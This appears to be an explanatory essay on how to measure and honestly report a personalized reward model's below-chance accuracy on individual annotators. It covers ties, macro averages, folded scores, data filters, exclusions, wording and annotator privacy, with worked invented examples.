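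The report should include a separate estimate, from a fitted distribution, of how many people have true rates below 50%, because readers can easily mistake the difference between the two numbers for that count. In the earlier invented example where true rates varied by 8 points, the difference was about 45, but about 60 people had true rates below 50%.

Quoting the lowest score is even worse. If the model were equally good at predicting all 1,029 people and each had 15 comparisons, it would still have a 59% chance of scoring 20% or less on at least one of them.

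### Is chance really 50%?

Ties can move the chance level. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new metric for search results agreed with human judges more often than the standard metric. It put the chance level at about 53% because the standard metric produced more ties, and when one metric ties, only the other can be counted as agreeing with the judges.

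Counting ties as errors can put a preference model's accuracy below 50% even when the model doesn't tend to favor the responses the annotator rejected. *Personalized RewardBench* counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen response gets a strictly higher score, so a tie is an error. Under this rule, a model that gives both responses the same score in 10% of an annotator's comparisons and guesses on the rest will score 45% on average. Counting each tie as half a correct prediction restores the chance level to 50%, but the report should still give the number of ties.

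### How the model does on other people

Readers need to know how far a below-chance score is from both 50% and the model's usual accuracy. The first comparison shows whether the model tends to disagree with the annotator, and the second shows how unusual the annotator is.

The best general models in *Personalized RewardBench* average 70–75% without a user profile, so a score of 50% for one annotator is 20 to 25 points below average. Suppose such a model gets 100 of 200 comparisons right for an annotator, which gives a confidence interval of 43% to 57%. There is no evidence that the true rate is below chance, but the model is clearly much worse at predicting this person than most people. A report that listed only scores below 50% would omit this annotator.

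The 70–75% isn't a universal baseline, though. Many models in the same benchmark scored in the 60s, and one small model scored 48.5% on questions about arts and entertainment. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't measure accuracy for individual users. A language model wrote both responses to each question, one to satisfy the user's stated needs and the other to avoid them. Human raters scored the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 on average for general qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The paper treats both as equal in general quality, but this difference in ratings may partly explain the models' success.

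General models average about 60% on PRISM, so a score of 50% is much less unusual there. As in the diagnostic tests, the most useful baseline is the same model's accuracy on other people who judged the same comparisons.

### Averages over groups

Researchers who worry about minorities often report macro accuracy, which is the average of the groups' accuracies, with each group weighted equally. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported it for a reward model that describes the user's tastes and writes a scoring rubric before it judges the responses. They sorted PRISM comparisons into clusters with similar inferred preferences. Macro accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 65.3% over all comparisons, and accuracy in the lowest cluster was 58%. They conclude that the model doesn't overfit to majority tastes.

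The result suggests that this model's accuracy is about the same in small groups as in large ones. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model in the same paper scored 63.4% over all comparisons but only 60.6% in the macro average, so it seems to do worse on the small groups. But neither average measures accuracy for individuals. The median group has 105 comparisons. If they came from seven people with 15 each, the model could score 70% on six of them and 35% on the seventh, and the group's accuracy would still be 65%. Every group could have one person in seven far below chance like this, and the macro average would not change.

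If the model's true accuracy were the same in every group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points between groups of 105 comparisons. The observed standard deviation was 4.0, so the spread doesn't show that true accuracy differs between groups, let alone between people.

### Folded scores

Some summaries treat 35% and 65% as equivalent. The simplest folds each score around 50%, so that 35% becomes 65%. The average for two annotators with these scores is then 65% instead of 50%, and a reader would think that the model predicts both fairly well.

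Folding is legitimate if the aim is only to measure how much information the model's verdict carries about the annotator's choice. But training a chatbot on the model doesn't reverse the verdicts for annotators on whom the model scores below chance. The chatbot will move towards what one annotator likes and away from what another likes, and the folded score can't show which is which. Squared correlations, bits of information and average distance from 50% hide the direction too. All these measures should appear only next to the unfolded score.

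### Removed annotators

Readers need the results with and without any excluded annotator, whether or not the exclusion was justified. Schmidt and colleagues give a good example. A separate team managed the annotators and had to ignore both metrics when deciding whom to exclude. It could drop someone who failed attention checks, for example, or who rarely agreed with the rest of the group. In the end it dropped one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

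This shows that the exclusion hardly affected the headline result, but 14 reviews out of almost 950 were unlikely to make much difference. A study of below-chance scores should also report the excluded annotators' own scores, or at least the number of annotators below 50% with and without them, because the headline result can stay almost the same when a below-chance annotator is excluded. For example, suppose a model averages 65% on 199 annotators, none of them far below chance, and scores 30% on one more. Restoring that person lowers the average by less than 0.2 points but raises the number of annotators far below chance from zero to one.

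### Removed comparisons

Data filters can remove dissent without anybody deciding to exclude a person. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena in three steps:

| Data remaining | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33,000 pairs, 13,383 users | 68,371 pairs, 1,396 users |
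| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 pairs, 1,004 users | 52,580 pairs, 1,294 users |
| Questions on which reasonable people might disagree | 3,927 pairs, 353 users | 26,663 pairs, 734 users |
| Pairs that divide five language models | 1,338 pairs, 131 users | 16,705 pairs, 720 users |

The benchmark keeps about 1% of the Chatbot Arena users and half of the PRISM users. That is reasonable for a test of personalisation, but a count of below-chance annotators among the users it keeps (last row) wouldn't describe the users before filtering (first row).

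The final step, which is the most important here, drops pairs on which all five language models agree, for being "too obvious or adversarial". Ryan and colleagues say that a user may have chosen a nonsensical answer by accident or out of mischief, which suggests that the filter also removes pairs where the models unanimously opposed the user. But they also describe the removed pairs as "100% accurate", which suggests that it removes only pairs where the models correctly predicted the user's choice.

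The two versions would affect scores very differently. In an invented example, a typical annotator and a dissenter each label 40 pairs, and the panel of five models is unanimous on 20 of each annotator's pairs. The preference model always matches the panel on those 20. The typical annotator agrees with the panel on 17 of them, and the dissenter on 6.

| Pairs in the test | Typical annotator | Dissenter |
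|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Without the unanimous pairs | 11 of 20 (55%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Without only those unanimous pairs where the annotator agreed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |

The score for the dissenter looks almost ordinary under the first version of the filter, while the score for a typical annotator falls below chance under the second. Anyone who reports individual scores on filtered data should therefore also report them for the unfiltered data. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the five models on the panel, scored only 54% on the remaining PRISM pairs without information about the user, perhaps partly because the filter had removed pairs on which it agreed with the other four models. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on the same filtered data.

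### Which tests the researcher ran

If a report gives only a low score and an explanation for it, readers can't tell which other explanations the researcher ruled out. The report should also list the diagnostic tests with their results, and note any tests that were impossible or inconclusive. For example, it should state if nobody else judged the same pairs, because readers then know that the data can't be used to distinguish a conflict of preferences from a shortcut.

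The report should also mention every breakdown of the score that the researcher tried. Suppose a model's true rate on an annotator is 38% on every topic, and the researcher splits 100 comparisons evenly into ten topics. The model has about a 76% chance of scoring above 50% on at least one of them. A report that mentioned only that topic would make the low score look like a problem with the other nine topics.

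### Wording that fits the evidence

Much of the confusion about below-chance scores comes from words that name a cause before anyone has found one. "Failed to generalise" is true of almost any low score but sounds like a diagnosis. "Unreliable" and "adversarial" blame the annotator, and "unusual tastes" assumes that the model and the data are fine. The wording should get stronger only as the evidence does:

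| What the researcher has found | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| The score is low, but its interval includes 50% | "The model predicted 5 of this annotator's 15 choices, which is too few comparisons to show a true rate below 50%." |
| The whole interval is below 50% on fresh comparisons | "The model's verdicts oppose this annotator's choices." |
| The labels are correct, the annotator's choices are consistent, and most other people who judged the same pairs side with the model | "This annotator's preferences conflict with those of the others who judged these pairs." |
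| Most of those other people side with the annotator | "The model is wrong about these pairs for most people." |
| The annotator says that the recorded choices are backwards | "The data file probably reverses this annotator's choices." |

The second wording is useful because it gives the direction of the error and is true whether the cause is taste, a shortcut or a swapped column. The third is limited to "the others who judged these pairs" because five people's choices don't establish what most people want.

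### When readers could identify the dissenter

A score far below chance can single out one person. If the report also gives that person's country, age and favourite topics, colleagues or other annotators may recognise them. This could have serious consequences for someone who dissents on religion or politics, and a paid annotator known for low agreement might lose work.

Schmidt and colleagues replaced annotators' identities with one-way hashes, codes that can't easily be turned back into names, and left out free-text comments. Both are sensible precautions, but hashes don't hide an annotator's pattern of choices. If the comparisons are public, anyone can run the model on them, find the one annotator with 76 correct out of 200, and read everything else that person wrote.

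Reporting results with and without an excluded annotator can also reveal that person's score. Suppose the mean is 65.00% for 199 annotators and 64.83% for 200. Multiplying each mean by its number of annotators and subtracting gives 31% for the excluded annotator, with a rounding error of at most 2 points. If the means are given as 65.0% and 64.8%, the error could be up to 20 points. One decimal place is therefore safer, and it is precise enough for most readers.

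Openness conflicts with privacy here, but less than it seems to, because the distribution of scores can be reported without names, demographics or topics, and a plot can group comparison counts into ranges. Details about a single dissenter can be shared with researchers who agree to keep them confidential, or included in the paper if the annotator consents after seeing the text.

### What existing standards leave out

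Model cards and disaggregated evaluation are established ideas that cover parts of this. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Disaggregated evaluation is the wider practice of breaking results down by group. Both would reveal a model that worked badly for older people, for example. But somebody has to choose the groups, and people whose tastes a model gets backwards may share no demographic trait.

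A little evidence suggests that people's preferences often don't follow demographic groups. Ryan and colleagues had a language model describe each PRISM user's preferences, then plotted the descriptions by similarity. People from the same demographic group did not form clear clusters. This is only a visual check on preferences that a language model inferred, so it can't rule out a connection between preferences and demographics.

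The third idea, disagreement deconvolution, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2021, comes closest. It estimates each annotator's stable opinion by allowing for random inconsistency, then compares a classifier's predictions with those opinions instead of the majority vote, which can hide disagreement. However, the result is still a score for the whole population, so a model that is slightly wrong about everyone can get the same score as one that is badly wrong about a few people.

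Benchmark papers often add confidence intervals. *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, gives intervals of about ±3 points for models' accuracy in each subject area. These intervals show how precisely the test measures average accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy varies from person to person.

These methods can be used as they are. A model card already has a place for quantitative results, and a funnel plot would fit there, along with the observed and expected numbers of annotators on whom the model scores below 50%.

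### One case, reported badly and well

The earlier case of an annotator with 200 fresh comparisons, in its "conflict" version, shows what the difference looks like in practice. Suppose also that this person was one of 20 low scorers whom the researchers retested, and that they confirmed 9 of 10 recorded choices. Here is a bad report, with invented personal details:

> Annotator 417, a retired teacher from Malta, was an outlier. The model scored 38% on her, worse than random guessing, because it failed to generalise to her unusual preferences. Reversing its predictions gave 62%, which confirms that she wants the opposite of what most people want. We removed her from the final results.

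The 38% score is given without a comparison count, so it could mean 3 correct out of 8. The 62% is just 100% minus 38%, so it isn't further evidence. The report omits anyone else's choices, so nobody can check whether her preferences are unusual. It also omits how removing her changed the results. Her former colleagues might well recognise her from the report.

A better report is longer, but not by much:

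> We retested the 20 annotators with the lowest initial scores, using a different prompt for each new comparison. For one of them, the model predicted 76 of 200 choices correctly (38%, 95% interval 31% to 45%). Guessing would produce a score this low with probability 0.0004, below our threshold of 0.0025 for 20 tests, so the model tends to contradict this annotator's choices. The annotator confirmed 9 of 10 recorded choices and made the same choice on 41 of 50 repeated pairs. Five other people judged the same 200 pairs. The model agreed with their majority on 160 pairs, and the annotator agreed with it on 60. A model fitted to the annotator's choices was 70% accurate on held-out ones, compared with 39% for models fitted to the other five people's choices. The original model also scored 38% on pairs whose responses were similar in length. We conclude that this annotator's preferences conflict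 with those of the other five, and that response length does not explain the conflict. We did not ask for the annotator's reasons, so we do not know what explains it. We include this annotator in all our results.

In the "shortcut" version of the case, the first four sentences could stay the same, but the conclusion would be about the model's preference for long responses.
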